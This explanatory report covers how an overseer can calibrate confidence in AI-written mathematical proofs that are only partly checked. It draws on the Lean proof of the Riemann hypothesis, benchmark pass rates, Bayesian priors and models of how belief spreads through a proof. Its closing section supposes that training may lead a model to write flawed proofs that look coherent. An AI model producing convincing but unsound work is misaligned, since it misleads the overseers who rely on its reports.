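# How Much to Trust an AI's Argument When Only Part of It Has Been Checked

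## What partial checking leaves uncertain

Partial verification is the checking of some, but not all, of the steps, cases or conditions on which a claim depends. Referees and auditors have always worked this way because few have time to check everything. AI systems have made the problem more pressing because they can produce proofs and derivations much faster than anyone can read them. In this report, the claimant is the AI system or the people presenting its output, and the overseer is the person or body that must decide how far to rely on the claim. The overseer needs to match their confidence to what the check covered, which takes some care because a check can succeed completely without answering the overseer's question.

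### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. As Cutts describes in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026), Alpöge offered a four-page brief and 17 million lines of code rather than a paper. The code is in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check inference by inference.

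In the brief, Alpöge said the written-out version was more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to post. Three days later he said the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Alpöge also conceded that his code was full of junk. The computer check of the proof still stands.

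Readers could check little for themselves. Anyone could read the four pages, but they were not much help. One expert wrote to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that the Lean code was the only reason to take the announcement seriously. But the code is far too long for anyone to read in full. Cutts estimates that reading it at ordinary speed would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days, or over 13 work-years, not counting time to think about what the lines mean.

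A reader who knew some Lean could still study the few lines that state the hypothesis and judge whether they express what Riemann meant. Anyone with a large enough computer could also run the checking programs. Dozens of people did so within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a further run on the University of Waterloo's servers, in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second checker found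 no errors in 1,484,729 declarations.

The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no human has read the whole proof. Readable versions have begun to appear, but each leaves something unproved or unchecked. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, drafted with AI help, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so a reader who checked every line would learn only that the result follows if those thirteen hold. A Google employee posted a 43-page exposition written with Google's model Gemini, but no mathematician had read it over as of November 30, according to *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* (Lausson, 2026). On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a shorter version of the code, about 76,000 lines long, which passed Rubinstein's checks the next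 day. Reading it at Cutts's speed would take about sixteen working days.

Some mathematicians care which kind of checking they can do. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is special because, in principle, one can go back over it without trusting anyone else. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". That seems a little strong when readers can rerun the check themselves, though rerunning a program is different from following an argument.

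### Forty steps, and time for five

Most arguments from AI systems come with much weaker support than this. Suppose a claimant presents a 40-step proof, in ordinary mathematical prose, that a certain formula gives the right answer for every whole number. A step is one inference that a person can judge right or wrong by itself. For example, step 17 either follows from steps 9 and 12 or does not. The overseer has time to examine only five steps in full, so this is a spot check. The overseer finds all five correct and leaves the other 35 unread.

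After a partial check, the overseer may want to know whether the conclusion is true, whether the argument is valid, whether any faults in it can be repaired, or whether what was checked is what was claimed. People easily confuse these four questions, and the answers can differ.

The most common mismatch is between whether a conclusion is true and whether the argument for it is valid. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), yet the hypothesis was true all along. Similarly, the formula may be right for every whole number even if step 23 is nonsense. A bad step removes the support the argument gave, but not any other reasons to believe the conclusion. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, illustrates this by imagining that every journal demands a machine-checkable derivation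 alongside each written proof. If the machine rejects the derivation, the theorem may still be true, and even the written proof may be fine, since the error could be in the translation. If the machine accepts it, Pelc argues, readers should gain confidence in the theorem but not necessarily in the written proof.

De Toffoli and Duede point out that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, yet still establish their conclusions. An overseer who finds an error in a long argument therefore learns little from that alone about whether the argument can be repaired. Suppose step 12 divides by some quantity and the claimant has overlooked that it might be zero. If one extra line handles the zero case, step 12 has a repairable gap, which someone can fill without changing the conclusion. If nothing can handle that case and the later steps need it, the error is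 fatal to the argument.

A second proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a conclusion can be true while the argument for it remains in doubt. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The draft's conclusion is true, because the Lean proof establishes it, but that doesn't settle whether Masullo can fix the problems reported in the argument.

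The last question, whether the thing checked was the thing claimed, is the easiest to forget. Suppose the claimant says in the summary that the formula holds for every whole number, but step 40 shows only that it holds for every *sufficiently large* whole number. All 40 steps could be correct and the claim would still be unproved. When a computer has done the checking, "statement fidelity" means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the claim made in words.

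Two versions of an argument may also fail to match. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's announced result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. The three found that the Lean proof released with the result does not correspond to the written proof, so a successful run of the Lean proof is no evidence that the written proof is sound. Torres observes that Alpöge's release avoids this problem because it has no written proof. However, the checkers had certified only the theorem, which was true, and the brief announcing it also contained a false page count.

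### Steps, cases and the statement

The overseer can spend some of the available time checking cases instead of steps. A case is one instance of a general claim. Here, the overseer could work out the right answer for the number 1,000 by a slower method and compare it with the formula's result. For the Riemann hypothesis, a case would be a single zero, which the overseer could locate by computation to see whether it lies on the critical line.

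Checking cases and checking steps give different information. One failed case refutes the general claim, which a failed step cannot do. A thousand successful cases cover only a thousand of infinitely many numbers, and they give no evidence about whether step 23 is valid. A successful step check supports the argument only at that step, and only if the checker judged it correctly.

Checking the statement means comparing what the argument would establish with what the overseer needs. This alone gives no reason to think the claim is true, but it determines which claim the other checks are about. Because a statement is usually short, checking it often takes the least effort of any available check, and it is sensible to do early. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres lists. The first two concern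 the statement, and are whether the formal version matches the informal one and whether the code proves that version rather than some other. The other two are whether the code compiles and whether it exploits a bug in the checker.

### How a settled fact can have a probability

When an overseer says a mathematical claim is 75% likely to be true, the probability describes the overseer's confidence after doing only some of the relevant reasoning. The formula is either right for every whole number or it isn't, and that won't change.

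About one in fourteen numbers near 1,000,003 is prime, so someone who knows nothing else about 1,000,003 should start with about a 7% probability that it is prime. Its last digit rules out 2 and 5 as factors, and about 18% of numbers of that size that pass those tests are prime. Its digits add up to 4, which rules out 3 and raises the probability to 27%. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder, which raises it to 32%. Testing all 168 primes below 1,000 would show that 1,000,003 is prime. It was prime all along, but each percentage was a reasonable estimate for someone who had done only the checks up to that point.

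Textbook probability theory can't represent uncertainty about whether an unread step is valid, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, as though the reasoner had unlimited time. Theories such as logical induction are attempts to set rules for a reasoner who hasn't finished working things out. For most practical purposes, an overseer can treat the unread steps like any other unknown.

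### From prior to posterior

The probability that the overseer gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. What carries the overseer from one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Odds of a:b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b), so 1:1 means 50% and 3:1 means 75%. Bayes' rule then reads:

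posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the overseer starts at 1:1 odds that the 40-step argument contains no fatal error, then checks the five steps that look most likely to fail, and all five pass. If the argument is sound, those steps were certain to pass, assuming the overseer never objects to a correct step. If it has a fatal error, they might still have passed, because the error may be among the other 35. Suppose the overseer estimates that a faulty argument would survive this check one time in three. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 1/3, or 3, so the posterior odds are 3:1, a probability of 75% that the argument has no fatal error.

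Among 120 such arguments, 60 sound and 60 faulty, all the sound ones would pass, along with 20 of the faulty ones. Three quarters of the 80 that pass would therefore be sound.

The result depends almost entirely on two numbers, the likelihood ratio and the prior. If the overseer had picked five routine steps, a faulty argument would have passed almost as readily as a sound one, and the ratio would have been barely above 1. The prior matters just as much. On November 20, a reader who had seen only Alpöge's four pages and remembered the long record of failed proofs might have given the proof a one in a thousand chance of being correct, or odds of 1:999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would have moved that reader to 3:999, about 0.3%. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of about a thousand. The Lean result could provide a far higher ratio than that, because a false proof would have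 had almost no chance of passing several independently written checkers.

The 75% is the probability that the argument is sound. The probability that the formula is true should be at least as high, since the formula could still be true even if the argument is faulty.

Whether 75% was a good figure depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often claims prove true. Of the claims that a calibrated overseer holds at 80%, about 80% prove true. One claim cannot show much about calibration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an exchange where Claude, apparently unaware of the announcement, put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. For a calibrated forecaster, about one in 2,000 events given a 0.05% chance will happen, so the miss could have been bad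 luck. Mowshowitz does not think it was, and neither did Claude on reflection. People are much more likely to ask whether somebody is about to prove the Riemann hypothesis when somebody just has, and Claude later said its largest mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence.

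## Setting a starting probability from known error rates

The overseer of the 40-step proof started at even odds, which nothing so far has justified. People usually justify a prior by looking at how often similar past claims, which statisticians call a reference class, turned out to be wrong. If 20 out of 100 comparable proofs contained a fatal error, the overseer could start with an 80% probability, or odds of 4:1, that the next proof has no fatal error.

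The hard part is deciding what counts as comparable. The same proof can be classed with all mathematical proofs, with AI-written proofs, or with proofs of problems that experts had failed to solve, and these classes can have very different error rates. A narrow class resembles the new proof more closely, but it usually has few members, which makes its error rate uncertain. The recorded rate also depends on how hard people looked for errors and what they counted as an error. For example, a count that includes misprints is of little use to an overseer worried about fatal errors.

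### Errors in published mathematics

In 1935 Maurice Lecat published *Erreurs de mathématiciens des origines à nos jours*, a catalogue with more than 130 pages of mistakes by well-known mathematicians from antiquity onwards. It gives no error rate, because Lecat did not count the correct results. It must also greatly undercount the errors, because he included only false statements and faulty proofs that somebody had already noticed.

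Joseph Grcar's *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* (2013) took a more systematic approach by counting the corrections that journals print. Dividing such a count by the number of papers published gives a correction rate. This rate understates how often papers contain errors of any kind, because an error is counted only if someone notices it, the author admits it and the journal publishes a notice. It could still overstate how often papers contain fatal errors, because some notices only fix small slips.

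In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described two errors in his own work that took years to come to light. While lecturing around 2000 on a paper he had written some seven years earlier, he discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong, though he managed to work around it. The other error was in a theorem that he and Mikhail Kapranov had published around 1990. Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. He thought that experts rarely check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it looks like other arguments that work. Two anecdotes can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that counts of corrections leave out many errors. More recently, Quanta Magazine reported that an AI had found an object that, according to an influential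 1996 paper, could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong.

Language models can search for errors that readers haven't yet noticed. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated system over tens of thousands of mathematics preprints. The share of papers with a flagged error ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview, and was 11.4% in dynamical systems. The system wrote its own proofs, compared them with the paper's, and flagged anything it then judged to be false or, in at least one case, incomplete.

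Rivin did not measure how many of the flags were false alarms or how many errors the system missed, so the percentages could be too high or too low. Some individual verdicts also raise doubts about the system. It flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and for four of them its verdict was that both Euler and the model were wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about its own figures. It gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others, and the total number of papers as both over 37,000 and over 65,000, while the table adds up to about 49,000. These figures are a poor basis for a prior.

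In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, derivations and table entries, in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both percentages hold for the whole sample, the true average is about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper.

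Most of those mistakes are minor. The checker flagged a potentially substantive one in 23.8% to 36.0% of papers, depending on the venue. The rate of fatal errors is probably lower, because Bianchi and colleagues count a mistake as substantive if it might change a result or merely confuse a typical reader. One of their examples is a paper that overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100. These are also machine-learning papers, in which a proof is often a small part of the paper.

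Thorough reviews can find many errors even in experts' work. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult mathematics problems with definite answers. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a review found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI revised 135 and removed 12. These errors were faults in test questions or their answers, so the rate doesn't carry over to journal articles, which are refereed and rest on proofs.

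None of these sources gives the share of published proofs that contain a fatal error. Between 1% and 10% seems a reasonable guess. An AI-written proof that nobody has refereed belongs to a different class, so this range may not apply to it.

### AI-written proofs that referees have graded

The best evidence on AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, a project where mathematicians test AI systems on problems that people have solved but not yet published. The third batch, in October 2026, had ten problems, each with a known proof of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt per problem, with no human help. About 30 expert referees graded the answers double blind, scoring correctness separately from exposition and from credit to earlier work (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026).

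| System | What it is | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic software that combines GPT-6 Astra with other models | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's model, tested directly | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | Academic software built on two OpenAI models | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | Anthropic's software for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | Software for Kimi K3, a model anyone can download | 0 of 10 |

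Referees gave each answer a correctness score between −1 and 1, and an answer passed if its average was at least 0.5 (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). A wrong answer could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. First Proof (2026) introduced the negative marks to encourage systems to stay silent when they had no correct answer. Siege stayed silent on five problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted passed (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). For an overseer who already has a proof from Siege, the 60% pass rate among submitted proofs is a better starting point than the 30% rate across all ten problems.

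In the second batch, in June, the organizers passed proofs whose flaws were minor and likely to be easy to patch. Some answers were borderline, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as six or seven out of ten. ProofCouncil's developers, whose system earned that score, claim six of nine in *ProofCouncil* (2026), excluding one problem that technical faults kept the system from answering. The grading standard is close to what an overseer needs when asking about fatal errors, but borderline grading can evidently change the pass rate by ten percentage points. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the batches to get a larger sample, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

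For a new proof of an open problem, the third-batch rates are probably too high. The organizers chose problems with known short solutions, and an open problem may not have one. The referees also met for only two days, so they may have missed some errors. The sample is small, too. With seven passes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying pass rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

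The choice of test matters as much as the choice of system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The same model passed 70% of the problems in First Proof. FrontierMath tests the answer, which a model can get right with a faulty argument, while the First Proof referees in Pittsburgh read the argument. An overseer judging a proof should therefore use 70% as the starting probability that it is correct.

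### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems, and it withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), which cites OpenAI's change log, one sign error led to all three withdrawals. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they regard as normal for research at this level.

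Within a day, somebody had found three of the 722 manuscripts to be wrong, and OpenAI had withdrawn them. That is 0.4% of the total, but very few people can have read many of the other 719 closely by then. If experts had properly read 50 manuscripts, including the three bad ones, the error rate among those 50 would have been 6%. Nobody knows how many they had actually read, so 0.4% is a lower bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it.

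Adding the 14 repaired proofs raises the figure to 17 in 722, or 2.4%, but that combines repairable gaps with fatal errors and is still a lower bound. In a note quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". Leech and colleagues found that about 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof, so most of the remaining errors are probably among the other 58%.

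The three withdrawals are also weaker evidence about the model than three separate mistakes would be, because the model made one mistake and two other manuscripts inherited it. The release contains 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. If manuscripts on the same problem were always all correct or all wrong, the 722 would provide only as much evidence about the model's error rate as 372 unrelated manuscripts. The number of independent tests may be even smaller, because some of the problems depend on each other.

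One manuscript deals with Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If either has a fatal error, the proof as written fails too, so an overseer should give the manuscript a lower starting probability of being correct than a similar one that stands alone. When OpenAI withdraws a manuscript, the overseer should immediately doubt everything that uses it, but has much less reason to doubt unrelated work.

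### Successes without a denominator

Reporting bias makes AI systems' records look better than they are, because people announce successes far more readily than failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of ten results and put the cost of each at less than $2,000. Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The ten successes could have come from 12 attempts or from 1,000, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from them.

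In the third batch of First Proof, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one of the five systems, but only one system solved more than seven. A company that ran all five and announced only the successes would appear to have a perfect record.

In October, OpenAI did disclose that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It announced results on about 9% of them. Only 63% of those results claim to solve the problem in full, so the rate of claimed full solutions is about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues.

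The 9% is the chance that the model, given one of these problems, produced something OpenAI chose to announce, not the probability that a particular manuscript is correct. The failed attempts still matter to someone judging a manuscript, because the more unsound proofs the model writes, the more likely it is that one passes OpenAI's screening.

Suppose a model writes 300 sound proofs and 1,000 unsound ones, and the screening lets through all the sound proofs and 5% of the unsound ones. The company would release 350 proofs, of which 50, or 14%, would be unsound. If the model had written only 100 unsound proofs, the same screening would let through five, and fewer than 2% of the released proofs would be unsound. A reader who saw only the two sets of released proofs could not tell which was more reliable.

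### Working out a prior

Suppose GPT-6 Astra produced the 40-step proof in response to a single query. The proof answers a previously open question and has no Lean version. The claimant passed it on only after a second AI model had read it and found no fault. The overseer wants to estimate the probability that the proof has no fatal error.

The overseer can start with the record of the system that wrote the proof. GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten problems in First Proof. With so few results, a common precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 8 out of 12, or 67% (odds of 2:1). If the overseer did not know which system had written the proof, they could start with 46%, based on the five systems' combined record of 23 passes in 50 attempts.

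The next adjustment is for difficulty, since the question was open and is probably harder than one with a known 12-page solution. If it were no harder, the odds would stay at 2:1. A much lower estimate comes from the October release, where OpenAI announced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. Those are odds of about 1:10, or a twentieth of 2:1. That is too pessimistic for a proof that already exists, because the model may have produced no proof at all on many of the other problems. The overseer could instead multiply the odds by a quarter, which is near the geometric mean of a twentieth and 1, to get 1:2. This is the least certain of the adjustments.

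The last adjustment is for selection. If the second model would pass every sound proof but only half of the unsound ones, its approval doubles the odds that the proof is sound, to 1:1. The prior is then 50%, the same as the overseer's starting figure.

That doubling assumes the claimant made a single attempt. Suppose the claimant had GPT-6 Astra write four proofs and presented one that the second model accepted. For simplicity, suppose also that the four proofs are either all sound or all unsound, and that the second model judges each separately. If they are all unsound, the chance that the second model accepts at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%. Its approval is then almost no evidence of soundness, and the prior is about 35% instead of 50%. It is therefore worth asking a claimant how many attempts there were.

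A different overseer could reasonably compare the proof with the manuscripts in the October release, which also address open problems and come from an OpenAI model. If the three withdrawals account for only a tenth of the fatal errors, about 30 of the 722 manuscripts have one, and the prior is 96%. If they account for only a fiftieth, about 150 do, and the prior is 79%.

The table shows the probability the overseer would assign under several reference classes, before and after the five-step check described earlier, which had a likelihood ratio of 3.

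| Reference class | Prior | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted for the October release | 9% | 24% |
| All five systems in First Proof | 46% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra in First Proof, adjusted for difficulty and selection | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra in First Proof, unadjusted | 67% | 86% |
| October manuscripts, if readers had found a tenth of the fatal errors | 96% | 99% |

The top and bottom rows are the hardest to defend. The 9% comes from counting every problem without an announced result as a false proof by the model, and the 96% depends on a guess about how many errors readers missed. The middle three rows are based on proofs that referees graded, and they span about 20 percentage points before the check and 14 after it.

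The choice of class also determines how much checking the overseer has to do. To reach 90% from a prior of 50%, the overseer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. From 67% a ratio of 4.5 is enough, while from 9% it takes nearly 90.

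## From confidence in steps to confidence in the conclusion

The overseer's 50% prior is for the whole 40-step proof. But someone reading a proof mostly forms opinions about single steps, for example that step 17 looks fine and step 23 looks shaky. The overseer has to turn these opinions into a probability for the whole proof, and the most obvious way to do that can be badly wrong.

### Multiplying along a chain

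Suppose the conclusion depends on every step, and an error in one step makes errors elsewhere neither more nor less likely. The probability that the whole chain is correct is then the product of the probabilities for its steps. For n steps, each correct with probability p:

P(all steps correct) = pⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the 40-step proof has a 67% chance of containing no error, and a 100-step proof has about a 37% chance. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, extends the calculation to 200 steps (less than 14%) and 400 steps (less than 2%). At 99.9% per step, a 100-step proof has about a 90% chance of containing no error. Few readers could tell a 99% step from a 99.9% step, but over 100 steps that difference determines whether the proof is more likely than not to be correct.

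The rule can also be used to work out confidence in the steps from confidence in the conclusion. If all 40 steps are equally risky, a 50% prior implies that each has a 98.3% chance of being correct, and finding any five of them correct would raise the probability only to 55%. The overseer reached 75% earlier because the five steps checked were the ones most likely to fail. The 75% figure requires each of those five to have had about an 8% chance of being wrong, against less than 1% for each of the other 35.

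The rule gives implausible results when applied to published mathematics. Avigad notes that even a short paper can contain hundreds of inferences. If a paper has 300 inferences and each has a 99% chance of being correct, the paper has only a 5% chance of being free of error, which is hard to reconcile with a fatal error rate anywhere near 1% to 10%. For 95% of such papers to be free of error, mathematicians could make only about one error in 6,000 inferences. Avigad concludes that people must be helped by something the multiplication leaves out, since they obviously can judge at least some proofs reliably.

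### Hume's regress

David Hume raised the same worry in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". One of his examples is a merchant's accounts, where confidence depends on the bookkeeper's skill and the length of the account. A long sum is a series of small additions, so if each were certain, the total would be too. Since nobody is certain of the total, Hume inferred that nobody can be quite certain of the small additions either.

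Hume then took the doubt further. Someone who estimates their own reliability could be wrong about that estimate, and about how likely it is to be wrong, and so on forever. Hume thought each new doubt must weaken the original belief until nothing remained of it. He didn't expect anyone to stop believing things as a result, and he concluded that belief comes more from custom and feeling than from reason.

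In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican accepts the first worry, at least for ordinary calculations, but rejects the regress. The best-known objection to the regress, which Millican traces to Thomas Reid in 1785, is that checking one's reliability can increase confidence. If an overseer expects to judge steps correctly 95% of the time, then finds from old records that the rate was 97%, the overseer has reason to be more confident. Hume himself observed that a mathematician grows more confident in a proof with every rereading, and more confident still when friends approve of it.

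In a second reply, Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) point out in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* that the usual reading of Hume multiplies probabilities where it should add them. Suppose a reader would be 90% sure of claim A if claim B were true, and 50% sure of A if B were false. If B is certain, A has a probability of 0.9. If B is itself only 90% likely, A falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.86. If B depends in the same way on a third claim that is 90% likely, A falls to 0.844. However many doubts the reader adds, A never falls below 5/6, because each new doubt lowers it by less than the one before. Repeatedly multiplying by 0.9 would take A toward zero, but that assumes A is certainly false whenever B is false.

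Millican's own objection is that nobody has a duty to keep questioning the accuracy of each new estimate. A person who gets 95% of quadratic equations right, and would lose $1,000 by getting the next one wrong, should pay up to $50 for insurance. That calculation uses a record of past answers. To go one level higher and question the 95% estimate, the person would need a record of how accurate such estimates had been. Hardly anyone keeps one, and there are no records for the levels above that. The same seems right for overseers, who should allow for their own error rate but doubt that allowance only if they have some evidence of how accurate it is.

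### What the product leaves out

Some conclusions have more than one supporting argument. Suppose the 40 steps form two independent 20-step arguments for the same formula, either of which would be enough. At 99% confidence per step, each argument has an 18% chance of containing an error, so the chance that both do is 3.3%, compared with 33% for a single 40-step argument. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) gives the general comparison. With an error rate of ε per step, a single argument of 2k steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ, and two independent arguments of k steps each both contain errors with probability (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)².

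Errors can also share a cause, like the sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawals. In a single chain, multiplying the steps' probabilities then gives too low a figure. If the 40 steps form ten groups of four, and the steps in a group are always all right or all wrong, the chain has only ten separate chances to fail, and the chance that every step is right rises from 67% to 90%. When two routes lead to the same conclusion, a shared cause makes it more likely that both fail. If there is a 2% chance that both 20-step arguments rely on the same faulty definition, the chance that both fail rises from 3.3% to about 5%.

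Some errors can be repaired. By October 10, readers of OpenAI's October release had found faults in 17 manuscripts, and 14 of those needed only repairs. If about four errors in five are repairable, a 1% error rate per step means a fatal error rate of 0.2% per step, and the 40-step proof has a 92% chance of containing no fatal error.

A conclusion can also make the steps before it more credible. If step 30 of the proof produces an equation that mathematicians already know to be correct, steps 1 to 29 are more likely to be correct, even though nobody has reread them. Viteri and DeDeo give the example of Whitehead and Russell's long proof that 1 + 1 = 2. People already believed that 1 + 1 = 2, so the proof mainly gave them a reason to trust its axioms.

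### Belief spreading through a network

Viteri and DeDeo built a model of how these kinds of support combine, in a paper later retitled *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*. They treat a proof as a network in which each claim is a node, and a link joins two claims if one relies on the other. A simulated reader holds each claim either true or false and keeps revising these judgments. When the reader reconsiders a claim, every linked claim that the reader holds true multiplies the odds in its favor by a fixed factor, and every linked claim that the reader holds false divides them by the same factor. The factor is e²ᵝ, where β is the strength of the link, and it corresponds to an error rate of

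ε = 1 / (1 + e²ᵝ)

The factor is 9 with a 10% error rate and 99 with a 1% error rate. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time the reader holds it true. Physicists use the same mathematics, the Ising model, to describe how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbors.

In this model, a claim gains support from the claims it relies on, which is deduction, and from the claims that rely on it, which Viteri and DeDeo call abduction. They can set the strength of deduction and abduction separately.

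They ran the model on 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof-checking system similar to Lean. These ranged from the Pythagorean theorem to the four-color theorem, and most of the networks had more than 10,000 nodes. They added four texts written by people: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In nearly all of them, a few claims had far more other claims relying on them than the rest did, in some cases hundreds of times more than average.

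In the simulations, the reader stayed unsure until the error rate fell below roughly 10%, when belief suddenly spread through the whole network and came close to certainty. At an error rate of 1%, belief in most of the theorems was above 99%. It was 98.9% for the four-color theorem, whose network has 12,407 nodes, even though multiplying 0.99 by itself 12,407 times gives less than 10⁻⁵⁴. The lowest figure was 90.6%, for Spinoza's metaphysics. Wiles's proof reached 94.1%. Viteri and DeDeo think its network is thin partly because an author writing for people doesn't mention every use of a common lemma.

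The jump requires many routes between claims. Influence fades exponentially along any one route, but the number of routes can also grow exponentially, and the jump comes when this growth balances the fading. It cannot happen in a simple chain or a tree, where only one route connects any two claims. The jump also requires deduction and abduction to be roughly in balance. If the reader relies too heavily on abduction, belief in the whole proof comes to depend on belief in its conclusion, and sound axioms are no longer enough to sustain it.

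The reader must also start out inclined to believe the claims. In the main simulations, the initial probability of each claim was 75%. When it was close to 50%, some parts of the network could settle on all their claims being true and others on all their claims being false. The links provide no basis for choosing between these outcomes, because a set of claims that are all false is as consistent as a set that are all true. The network pools thousands of mild inclinations into one strong belief. That would be good evidence if each inclination came from a separate look at the mathematics, but much weaker evidence if they all came from a general impression that the author seems competent.

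Viteri and DeDeo say they are describing how people come to believe proofs, not when they ought to. A theorem with a logical error may still lead to many reasonable-looking results, and mathematicians could then come to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". Fatal errors might affect the shape of the network, but testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs for comparison, which the study did not have.

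### When the text is made to look coherent

This missing comparison matters a great deal for proofs by AI systems. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* quotes Tao as saying that flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface, with subtle errors that seem stupid once found. Today's models make fewer mistakes than the ones he was describing, but the mistakes that remain aren't necessarily easier to see.

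Coherence is evidence that a proof is sound only to the extent that flawed proofs lack it. Suppose 95% of sound proofs seem coherent on a first reading, and so do 20% of flawed proofs by human authors. Apparent coherence then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favor of soundness. If training has taught a model to write text that readers find convincing, perhaps 80% of its flawed proofs seem coherent too, and the ratio drops to about 1.2. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute. An overseer reading such a proof might feel the sudden confidence that Viteri and DeDeo describe, even though the proof's coherence gives almost no reason for it.

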